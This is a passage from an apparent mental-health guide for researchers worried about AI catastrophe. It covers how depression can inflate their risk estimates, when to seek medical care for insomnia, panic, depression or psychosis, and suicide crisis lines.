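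Therapists still need to ask about a researcher's estimate of the risk, because illness may be raising it. Suppose her p(doom) climbs from 40% to 90% over six weeks with no important news, and in the same weeks she starts waking at four in the morning, loses her appetite and stops answering her friends. A therapist who shares her fears might tell her that anyone would feel this way, and miss a depression that needs treatment. It would be better to treat the depression and ask for her estimate again two months later. If it has fallen to 45%, still without any important news, her illness was probably raising it. If it is still 90%, she could go through her reasons with a colleague who disagrees.

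A therapist can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the researcher's p(doom) must be causing her distress. Someone who answered the LessWrong question about therapy pointed out that some people with a high p(doom) have neither anxiety nor depression. The researcher may be miserable because her marriage is failing, and a therapist who spends every session on AI won't learn that.

No trial has compared these approaches in people who fear AI. The most sensible combination is probably for the therapist to know the field, offer no estimate of her own of the probability of catastrophe, and ask whether the client's estimate changes with evidence or with sleep and whether anything could lower it. Knowledge of the field helps because a therapist who has never heard of AI takeover may mistake a common opinion among researchers for a delusion. It also helps her notice when a client's belief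 isn't common among them, such as that a chatbot is sending him secret instructions because only he can stop the takeover.

### When to see a doctor

Many people who worry about AI don't need treatment. *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (Blashki, 2026) describes a patient who was persistently uneasy but had no panic attacks or clinical anxiety. Other people need ordinary medical care, and they shouldn't postpone it until they find a therapist who understands alignment. A doctor can treat insomnia or depression without having an opinion about AI, just as doctors treat depression in people dying of cancer.

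Doctors usually call insomnia chronic when someone has slept badly at least three nights a week for three months, but a researcher can ask for help much sooner. The usual first treatment is a form of CBT designed for insomnia. She should also see a doctor if panic attacks keep returning or she has begun to avoid places where she might have one. A first attack with chest pain needs urgent medical attention, because a heart attack can feel the same. Low mood or loss of interest on most days for two weeks may be depression, particularly if she is also eating or sleeping differently or can't manage her work.

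Someone who is losing contact with reality needs help the same day. The signs include hearing voices, being certain that an AI system is secretly watching or speaking to her, and barely sleeping for days while feeling full of energy. Scammell and DivineMango warn that conversations about AI doom can worsen conditions people already have. Someone who has had a psychotic or manic episode has good reason to skip them when she is unwell, and to ask a friend to tell her if she starts to sound different.

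Thoughts of suicide are an emergency, even when a researcher presents them as a conclusion from her forecast. The forecast doesn't support that conclusion. If catastrophe is ten years away, suicide would take those ten years from her, and if it never comes, the rest of a normal life. Hopelessness is also a symptom of depression, and it often lifts with treatment, whether or not her p(doom) changes. Anyone who has thoughts of suicide should tell someone now and not stay alone with them. People can call or text 988 at any hour in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Anyone in immediate danger should call the local emergency number.
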